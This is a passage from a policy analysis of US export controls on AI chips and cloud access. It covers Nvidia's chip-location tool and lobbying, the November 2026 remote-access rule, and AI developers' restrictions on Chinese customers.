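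It is less clear how the tool locates a chip. According to PC Guide, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the tool times signals to Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions timing. Nvidia didn't mention timing when it described the tool in May 2026, and said that customers could view their machines by the location in which they had enrolled them. If Nvidia relies on what the operator enters, the data are little better as evidence than the signed form in Alder's files. If the tool times signals, it can show that most chips in Southeast Asia are not in China.

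The requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia hasn't extended it to other foreign buyers, such as universities, ordinary companies and distributors. A front company could avoid it by claiming to buy servers for its own use, as the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

Nvidia says the tool covers "over 100,000" data-centre chips but doesn't say how many it has sold. Its revenue from computing chips was well over $100 billion in the year to January 2026. Even at $50,000 a chip, that is more than two million chips, so the tool covers the equivalent of at most about 5% of one year's sales. The share of chips at foreign neoclouds would be a better measure, but Nvidia hasn't published it.

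The operator sees the data and Nvidia hosts them. BIS can see them in an audit, but Nvidia hasn't said whether it will share anything between audits, Voltgrid News notes. If a customer's chips disappeared from the service and Nvidia kept shipping to that customer, prosecutors could cite the gap in Nvidia's own records as a red flag. This liability risk gives Nvidia a reason to act on what it sees, but also a reason to leave the monitoring to its customers.

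Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. Presumably Nvidia would decline that customer's next order. That would hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but not a front company set up for one large purchase. Chips already delivered would keep working, because the tool can't switch them off.

### Enforcement or dilution

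When Nvidia announced its location-checking tool, no law required such checks, so the tool went further than the law. It will probably make diversion harder at neoclouds that want to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could dilute the Act once it is in force. Under the committee's version, Commerce can require only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Nvidia could argue that its software meets that test, and officials might then accept a tool that a suspected smuggler installs and can remove. The customer's control over the software is its main weakness as a control, though it also helps Nvidia deny that the software is a back door.

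Washington could make the location check mandatory without hiding anything from buyers. Nvidia could publish exactly how a chip responds to a timed signal and build it so that it can't accept a shutdown order. Chinese buyers could then verify that the check wasn't a back door. Beijing might still object to Chinese-owned data centres abroad reporting to an American company that BIS can audit. If Beijing declared the US rules improper under Decree 835, helping to carry them out could become an offence.

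Any such tool's value also depends on what happens when a chip stops responding. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and 100 of them go offline for repair in a normal month. If the owner secretly sells 50 a month to a buyer in China, Nvidia sees 150 go offline, which a run of faults could explain, and after a year the owner has sold 600. Nvidia could expose the sales by making the owner return each broken chip or show it to an inspector. The Act's reporting rule would add pressure, because companies would have to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

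## Influencing how controls are written and enforced

Nvidia's tracking software may influence what officials require under the Chip Security Act. Companies also influence controls more directly by lobbying the people who write and apply them.

Some lobbying helps the controlling government. Suppose Country A limits chips that score 100 or more, and its officials don't know that an ordinary games console contains one that scores 105. If Alder tells them and they exempt consoles, the control loses nothing that matters. Alder might instead ask them to raise the limit to 150 so that it can sell its best chip in Country B. Alder profits either way, so its motive doesn't distinguish useful advice from dilution. Three questions work better:

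- Did the company make its request in public, where opponents could answer it?
- Can officials or outsiders check its evidence?
- Would the changed rule still serve the aim that the government gave for the control?

The question about the aim matters most, because a company can campaign openly for a change that ruins a rule. Secrecy is weaker evidence of dilution, because a company may have good reason to show officials its customer list in private. It is more worrying when the private evidence contradicts the public argument, as happened with chip tracking if Congressman Foster's account is right. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, is a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which made the public argument. He helped direct its nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to protect technology sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million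 lobbying push for chip sales*.

### The rule Nvidia attacked in public

*Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips freely. China, Russia and others already under restrictions remained barred from buying them. Everyone else, including Israel, Mexico, Poland and Switzerland, faced a cap on imports, which a government could raise by making an agreement with Washington. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining advanced AI through third countries.

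Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before its release. On 13 January, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, publicly attacked it. In its statement, Nvidia complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and that the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming PCs. The company argued that the rule would do nothing for US security. It also praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to such policies, a week before Trump took office again.

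On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) gave reasons similar to Nvidia's, including harm to innovation and heavy new burdens on companies. It also objected to treating dozens of countries as second-tier. BIS promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance, some of it on how companies could protect their supply chains from diversion.

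Nvidia made its case openly, and anyone could test its claim about gaming PCs by comparing the rule with the chips on sale. Nvidia gave no evidence for its claim about security, and later events count against it. Southeast Asian countries were in the capped group, and the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations both concern servers sold to companies there. A national cap would have limited how many chips reached the region, though it could not have identified a front company. BIS returned to country-based restrictions there in November 2026.

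Nvidia may not have caused the withdrawal. Foreign governments had objected too, and the new administration had little reason to defend a rule the previous one had issued in its last week. Nvidia had failed to persuade the previous administration, so the election probably mattered more than the company's statement.

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for an annual defence bill that contained the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

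Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigned for the Act, pointed out that in late 2024 buyers had reserved Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. That backlog supports the case for the Act only if chips for China use factory capacity that could otherwise supply Americans. Nvidia's order books could help show whether they do, but outsiders can't see them.

Nvidia and the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it. The administration worried that the bill would conflict with recent deals over chip sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

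By then Nvidia had become a serious lobbyist. Its spending on lobbying in Washington rose from $90,000 in 2022 to $500,000 in 2023, Goldman reports. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, it spent $1.9 million lobbying on export controls and several other issues, according to Legis1.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, stayed away because he did not consider Huang an objective source. Huang told reporters that the country should ensure "American companies have the best and the most and first", which is roughly what the Act would have required. Lawmakers left the Act out of the final bill, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls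 a major win for Nvidia. Five days after the meetings, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

The H200 licence then revived part of the Act by requiring the seller to protect American orders. But BIS can relax a licence condition by itself, whereas only Congress could have relaxed the Act. That difference greatly benefits a company with good access to the administration.

Access did not always get Nvidia what it wanted. In April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that cost $1 million a head. The administration then shelved its planned limits on the H20, as Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. But it imposed them later that month.

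Huang declined to testify at a public hearing on 11 June 2026 and dined privately with Republican senators the following month, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). Warren is one of his harshest critics, but her complaint matters for any company's lobbying, because senators who hear an argument at a private dinner don't hear the reply.

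*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the next defence bill. One of these is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. At the hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reports that Huang did not recall the comment. If Nvidia has changed its mind, it hasn't publicly explained what evidence led it to do so.

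### ASML and the machines already in China

The MATCH Act, another bill in the defence package, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. According to Faisal, negotiators have already softened one part of the bill. It would no longer ban ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would first have to get Washington's permission.

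The change matters because a servicing ban, unlike a sales ban, also affects machines already installed. If a tenth of a factory's working machines failed permanently each year without the maker's engineers, the factory would lose more than a quarter of them in three years. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it had a lot to gain from the softer wording, although Faisal does not identify who asked for it.

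There is a reasonable case for requiring a licence instead of banning the work. Engineers who visit a factory can see what it makes, and BIS could make reporting a condition of the licence. A ban would end those visits and push Chinese factories to train their own repairers. But officials can grant licences freely or trade them for something else, so the effect depends on how BIS reviews applications. A presumption of denial would make the requirement nearly as strict as a ban, while routine approval would make it little more than paperwork and weaken the controls.

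### Do lost sales pay for the rival's chip industry?

Much of Nvidia's lobbying rests on the argument that controls are self-defeating, because Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, and the money will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* quotes Huang in September 2025 dismissing the idea that China is two or three years behind: "They're nanoseconds behind us." He wanted foreign countries to build their systems on American technology. Asked whether he was really arguing for Nvidia's profits, he replied that wanting America's economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong".

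He is right that self-interest doesn't refute a claim, and some policy analysts outside the company make similar arguments. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the Act would speed up China's AI effort and make it harder for American chipmakers to get a fair market price. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compares the Act to the withdrawn Diffusion Rule.

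In an invented example, Alder sells 1,000 chips a year in Country B, where a local company, Birch, makes 500 and sells them for $10,000 each. Alder then has to stop selling there. Birch's factory is already running at full capacity, so Country B now gets 500 chips a year instead of 1,500. Birch can raise its price to $15,000, which gives it an extra $2.5 million a year.

Suppose every $2.5 million that Birch invests adds capacity for 100 chips a year. With only the extra income, it needs ten years to replace Alder's supply. If Country B's government also contributes $10 million a year, Birch needs two years. With only the government's money, it would need two and a half. Alder's lost sales therefore bring Birch's expansion forward by six months, provided the government would have spent the money anyway. If the government pays only because of Country A's control, the control caused all of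 the expansion. If Birch can't buy the machines, money from either source will add little capacity.

Nvidia's figures partly support the argument. China provided 17% of its revenue in early 2025, according to Fortune. The $2.4 billion it earned there from Hopper products in the quarter to October 2026 would be less than a tenth of its total sales even if those had not grown since the previous year. But China's share of revenue falls whenever sales elsewhere grow, and it doesn't measure how much of the Chinese market Nvidia has lost to local makers. Chen Jing's view that Chinese chips can already handle much of the work of running trained models is better support, though he expected more difficulty with training.

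The same record suggests limits on what Chinese factories can supply. Chinese companies spent that $2.4 billion on an older generation of Nvidia chips while their own government was discouraging the purchases, which they probably would not have done if local chips were nearly as good and available in quantity. ASML's sales also suggest that Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines. This evidence doesn't fit well with a gap of nanoseconds, though the gap could still be closing.

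China's limits on H200 imports weaken the case for reopening sales, because they protected Chinese chipmakers from competition even when Washington allowed it. Chinese officials may have imposed the limits because they learned from the US controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, Nvidia's argument works better as a criticism of the 2022 decision to impose controls than as a reason to lift them now.

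Chip controls and tool controls also depend on each other. Chip controls deny China computing power only as long as Chinese factories can't make enough substitutes, and tool controls keep those factories short of machines. Any concession that helps ASML service machines in China therefore makes Nvidia's prediction more likely to come true.

### When the government weakens its own controls

Companies can fairly object that governments themselves do much to weaken the controls. In May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction on 2 July, S&P Global reports. The same year it lifted its block on the H20 after about three months and suspended the affiliates rule after two. Former national security officials said, publicly or to Export Compliance Daily, that they feared Washington was trading security for a deal with Beijing.

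The White House also shapes what Congress writes. According to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*, White House officials gave congressional staff their views on the chip measures in late October 2026. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65% and expected policy concessions along the way.

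A company can't be blamed for every sale that such bargaining allows. A government that takes a share of the revenue gains its own reason to keep the sales going, whatever the company asks for. Officials can also refuse, as Trump did with Nvidia's B30A.

Still, the objection is a better defense for a company that uses a concession than for one that campaigned for it. Nvidia lobbied for the H200 concession for months, so it shares responsibility for it with the officials who granted it. It bears more responsibility if it gave them evidence it knew was wrong or incomplete, because they relied on it for facts they could not easily find elsewhere. Lobbying over enforcement deserves more suspicion than lobbying over rules. A rule change applies to every seller and eventually becomes public, while an approach to officials about one investigation, such as Teter's 2025 email about Megaspeed, may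 benefit only one company and never become public.

Officials already have a way to handle evidence from companies more openly. When BIS revised the chip rules in 2023, it summarised the industry's written comments and answered them in the published text. It could do the same for requests made by telephone or over dinner, leaving out customers' names and trade secrets. The record would be long for Nvidia alone, since CBS News reports that Teter spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick, several times a day.

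## Controlling access: cloud and AI model companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one, as long as the chip stayed outside China. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data centre could therefore legally buy American chips and sell their computing power to customers in Beijing. On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule that narrows this exception, and cloud companies now have to screen customers much as chip sellers do.

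### How renting differs from selling

Alder loses control of a chip once it delivers it. If a cloud company learns after a month that a customer is a front, it can cut the customer off, so the customer gets one month of computing rather than the chip's whole working life. The cloud company can also let a doubtful customer start small and watch what it does, while a chip seller has to decide once, based on what it knows at the time. But the cloud company can't take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

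Cloud companies have a harder time than chip sellers knowing who their customers are. A customer who buys 1,000 chips needs a building with a large electricity supply, which an inspector can visit, while one who rents them needs only an account and a way to pay. The provider may see a Singapore company with a Singapore bank account and local internet traffic, none of which reveals a parent company in Hangzhou. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't help with this, because the chips are where they should be.

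Continuing contact with customers also makes it easier for the opposing government to punish the provider. A chip seller can turn down an order without giving a reason, but a cloud company that cuts off a running service breaks a contract and causes a measurable loss the customer can sue over, as Telekom Deutschland did when it disconnected Bank Melli.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and creates two licence requirements.

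| | Data centres that serve restricted customers | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Anywhere in the world | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced AI chips while knowing that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Supplying advanced AI chips to any buyer |
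| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to monthly reports |

BIS chose the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would go elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add others. An earlier draft also named Norway and South Africa, according to the Korean news report *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026).

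An H200 scores about 15,800 on BIS's measure, so 12 million units is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. A customer could still do serious work below it. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in late 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same processing power as the H100, so 760 H800s running continuously would complete that run in about five months. A customer could go faster by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. This would need no licence unless the companies knew they were supplying parts of a larger arrangement that the rule covers.

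An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among its own buildings if it runs them as one system. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre later changes its customers. For example, a Thai operator that bought chips for local banks and then rented most of them to Alibaba would need a licence for the change, even though the chips had never moved.

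To stay within the rule, a cloud company has to find out:

- where each large customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- who owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly
- whether the customer is renting on behalf of someone else
- how much computing power all such customers use, across linked sites
- whether the work qualifies as a commercial recommender system

This is not entirely new to chip sellers. Since November 2023 the licence requirement for advanced chips has depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary already needed a licence to buy these chips, though it could rent them without one.

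Cloud companies have more reason to ask these questions than Alder had under the ordinary knowledge standard. Under the new rule, BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre won't or can't disclose its ownership (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). Missing information now counts against the sale, as it does for foundries. But the presumption works only when information is obviously missing, so it doesn't catch false answers supported by convincing documents.

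A company's headquarters can also give a false impression of who controls it. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a November 2026 CBS News report that Nvidia was selling its most advanced chips to companies that looked American but that Chinese entities controlled. Such a company might claim the American exemption for a data centre in Malaysia. BIS would learn from the monthly reports that the chips had gone there, but not necessarily who controlled the company.

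BIS still doesn't license cloud services. Its power over a foreign data centre comes from its control over the chips already inside and the chips the operator will want next. A data centre that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is weak against an operator that has already filled its data centre and signed a long contract. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments open to dispute, so an operator might contest a penalty for what it did before the rule.

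The Commerce Department may not have wanted the rule. The department said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If he is right, the agency that reviews the licences would have preferred not to require them. The rule calls for case-by-case review, which leaves officials plenty of discretion.

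### How providers and their customers reacted

Chinese companies had come to depend heavily on rented chips. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that rented foreign capacity makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026, and says that two thirds of Chinese overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. She estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China through its owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The range is wide because outsiders know little about who uses these data centres, which is the information the rule requires companies to collect.

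In August 2026, months before the rule, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were contacting data centres to reserve capacity before the rules changed, and that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so internally. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. Signing early would not have helped the companies for long, because existing arrangements also need licences.

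After the announcement, data centres began looking for other customers. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Liquid Compute's index for Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Jain named no buyers or sellers, and his business benefits if people believe capacity is changing hands. The 7% fall was also modest. The price was still 58% higher than a year before, and new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

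Those prices suggest that complying was fairly cheap for many providers. Suppose a Malaysian company rents 5,000 B300s to one Chinese customer at the October price. Fully used, they bring in about $338 million a year. If the company replaces that customer with American ones at the November price, it loses about $23 million a year. In the compliance inequality, m·V is therefore only how much more the forbidden customer pays than the next best one. That difference is small when chips are scarce, but it grows if hundreds of data centres look for new customers at once or if demand for AI computing falls.

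Smuggling may have become more tempting at the same time. Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. At the November price, renting a server with eight of these chips costs about $504,000 a year, so the top Shenzhen price equals almost seven years of rent. Chinese companies had little reason to pay that much while they could rent freely, but a rule that closes the rental market sends some of their demand to smugglers.

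Banks reacted faster than most data centres could. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion to operators serving ByteDance, Alibaba and other customers faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though none had been cancelled. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites ByteDance uses. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. Such a clause gives banks their own reason to check an operator's customers, and leverage even over operators that need no more chips. Banks also tend to over-comply, as their record with Iran shows. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected lenders to stay cautious even if Washington withdrew the rule.

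Governments in the region have reacted more cautiously. Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, according to a Financial Times report that Stan cites. Singapore was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives these governments a reason to cooperate.

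Beijing called the rule "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Decree 835 would let Beijing go further and order companies not to cut off Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks before the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. The truce ends more than a month before the licence deadline, so a provider with a valuable Chinese customer has good reason to apply for a licence and wait.

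### Limits that model developers set themselves

Developers that sell access to AI models over the internet restricted Chinese customers before any US rule required it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed the export classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The limits described here are therefore still largely the companies' own.

OpenAI's list of supported countries leaves out mainland China and Hong Kong. Developers there often used its models anyway, through foreign addresses and payment cards. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them, without giving a detailed reason, that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu quickly offered free usage or help with switching to their own models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service for eligible Chinese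 customers had not changed. The block therefore sent small developers to Chinese rivals, while larger ones could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its model, Claude, if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, including China. The rule applies wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's earlier terms covered only location, and it said Chinese companies had continued to use Claude through subsidiaries abroad. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Beijing parent is now barred. One that is 40% Chinese-owned may still be allowed, although Anthropic's wording also refers more generally to control.

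Anthropic said that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to serve the Chinese military or build competing models. The concern about competing models is also commercial, but an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that lost revenue from the policy would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up that much lawful business is over-compliance by the definition used here, though Anthropic did so deliberately, to serve an aim it shares with the controlling government, and not from fear of a fine.

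The best evidence of how well the limit works comes from cases where it failed. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It accused them of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which would not be unusual for a paying customer. Anthropic said the companies had used commercial proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts.

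These figures come from Anthropic, which used them to argue for stronger export controls. If they are accurate, the ban made access more expensive and less reliable, because the companies had to build networks of false accounts to get what they could otherwise have bought openly. The ban didn't prevent access, and nobody outside the companies can say how much more they would have used Claude without it.

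The case also shows that a service provider can monitor its customers' use and cut them off in ways Nvidia can't. Anthropic could look at the requests, link accounts that behaved alike and close them. In September 2025 it had detected hackers using Claude against about thirty organisations. It judged that they were working for the Chinese state and banned their accounts as it found them, but by then they had already broken into a few of their targets. A chip maker's sales records would not have revealed either episode.

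Restricting access to a model matters less when a good substitute is free. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a Chinese company that loses access to Claude can switch to one of these, though the quality is somewhat lower. A company that loses its rented Nvidia chips, by contrast, has to compete for a small supply of Chinese ones.

### Chinese companies under pressure from Beijing

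Chinese companies are also caught between the two governments, because Washington restricts their access to American technology while Beijing wants them to stop relying on it. Beijing enforces its own controls through chip buyers. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if the project was less than 30% complete.

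Complying by replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones is expensive. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, at 55% to 75% below that of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. A company would therefore need just over two to four Chinese chips to replace each H100, and would also have to pay for more electricity and rewrite software.

Alibaba and ByteDance found a way to satisfy both governments for a while. According to a Korean report on the draft rule, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that they were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. They broke no US rule because they bought no forbidden chips, and Beijing's instructions applied to chips inside China. The November 2026 rule directly targeted this practice. Alibaba has also developed its own AI chips.

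DeepSeek has moved further towards Chinese hardware, but not completely. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged it to train a new model on Huawei chips, and that after repeated technical failures it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei for running the model. By December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Both reports fit Chen Jing's prediction that Chinese chips would take over training last. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was also using smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the story.

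On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

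Much as BIS did from 2009 to 2026, the draft controls the transfer of technology but not its remote use. Alibaba could let a customer in Jakarta use a restricted model that runs in Hangzhou, but would need permission to install the same model on a server in Jakarta. The US rule makes it harder for Alibaba to rent that server. Together, these rules give Chinese developers strong reasons to keep their best models in China and run them on whatever chips they can get there.

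### Zoom, Apple and Anthropic

A provider that can cut off customers for one government can also do it for another. In May and June 2020, Chinese officials complained to Zoom, an American video-meeting company, about four online gatherings to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Zoom ended three of them and closed the hosts' accounts, although two of the hosts were in the United States and one was in Hong Kong. Zoom said that people in mainland China had joined those meetings and that it could not remove participants by country. It restored the accounts, admitted that it had been wrong to affect users outside the mainland, and promised that Chinese requests would not affect them again.

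In December 2020, US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in China who dealt with the Chinese authorities, with conspiring to disrupt the meetings. They alleged that he had helped invent evidence that the hosts were breaking Zoom's rules, so that colleagues in the United States would close the accounts. He has not stood trial. According to the complaint, China had blocked Zoom's service in September 2019, and the company had agreed to changes to restore it. Beijing could therefore put pressure on Zoom through both its access to the Chinese market and its employee in China. An American cloud company with staff in China is open to the same two kinds of pressure when it applies the remote-access rule.

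Apple has obeyed Chinese law mostly within China, but doing so conflicts with values it advertises elsewhere. It calls privacy a fundamental human right, yet in 2018 it moved the iCloud data of its mainland Chinese users to a partner owned by the Guizhou provincial government and began storing the encryption keys in China. It has also removed apps that Chinese law forbids, including VPNs, which get around internet censorship, and, in 2024, WhatsApp. Apple says it must follow the law wherever it operates, even when it disagrees, and that it has kept control of the keys. It depends on China for sales and for making most of its devices, so q·R is very large. Apple's case suggests that a company's stated principles are a poor guide to what it will do when the opposing government can stop its factories.

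Anthropic refused its own government's terms for using Claude. It had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would accept no restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic lost lawful business by refusing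 Chinese-owned customers and by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but Washington penalized it only for the second refusal. The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk, although the same continuing control lets a model developer cut off a customer in China.

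## The argument for using companies as enforcement points, premise by premise

A cloud company or model developer can cut off a customer at once, but it still has to know which customer to cut off and have a reason to do it. The case for relying on companies to apply controls therefore rests on five premises:

1. The company can see who the user is.
2. It can stop the supply.
3. It loses more by failing to apply the control than by applying it.
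4. The government would notice if it failed.
5. The opposing government cannot raise the price of applying the control beyond what the company will bear.

If all five premises hold for a sale, the company will apply the control with no official present. It is able to because it can see the user and stop the supply. The other three premises make it willing, and they restate the compliance inequality in words.

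The argument is fragile because it needs all five premises to hold at once. If each premise held for nine sales in ten and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold for only about six in ten. In practice the failures overlap, because a buyer that hides from the seller usually hides from the government too. All five premises therefore hold more often than this estimate for ordinary sales, and much less often for sales to smugglers.

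### Seeing the user and stopping the supply

Sellers learn things in the normal course of business that officials could not collect themselves, such as who placed the order, who paid and who called when the machine broke. Huang told senators that Nvidia has a global team that evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags. BIS has far fewer people watching. In testimony to a House committee, the head of the agency put its entire enforcement unit at 299 positions, for every kind of export it controls (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

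Companies can have information without using it. In September 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the export compliance of American chipmakers as "abjectly lacking", after examining AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Three months later *Export Controls* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that companies had updated their compliance programmes in response to the new chip rules. Both findings can be true, since a company can rewrite its programme without asking its buyers harder questions.

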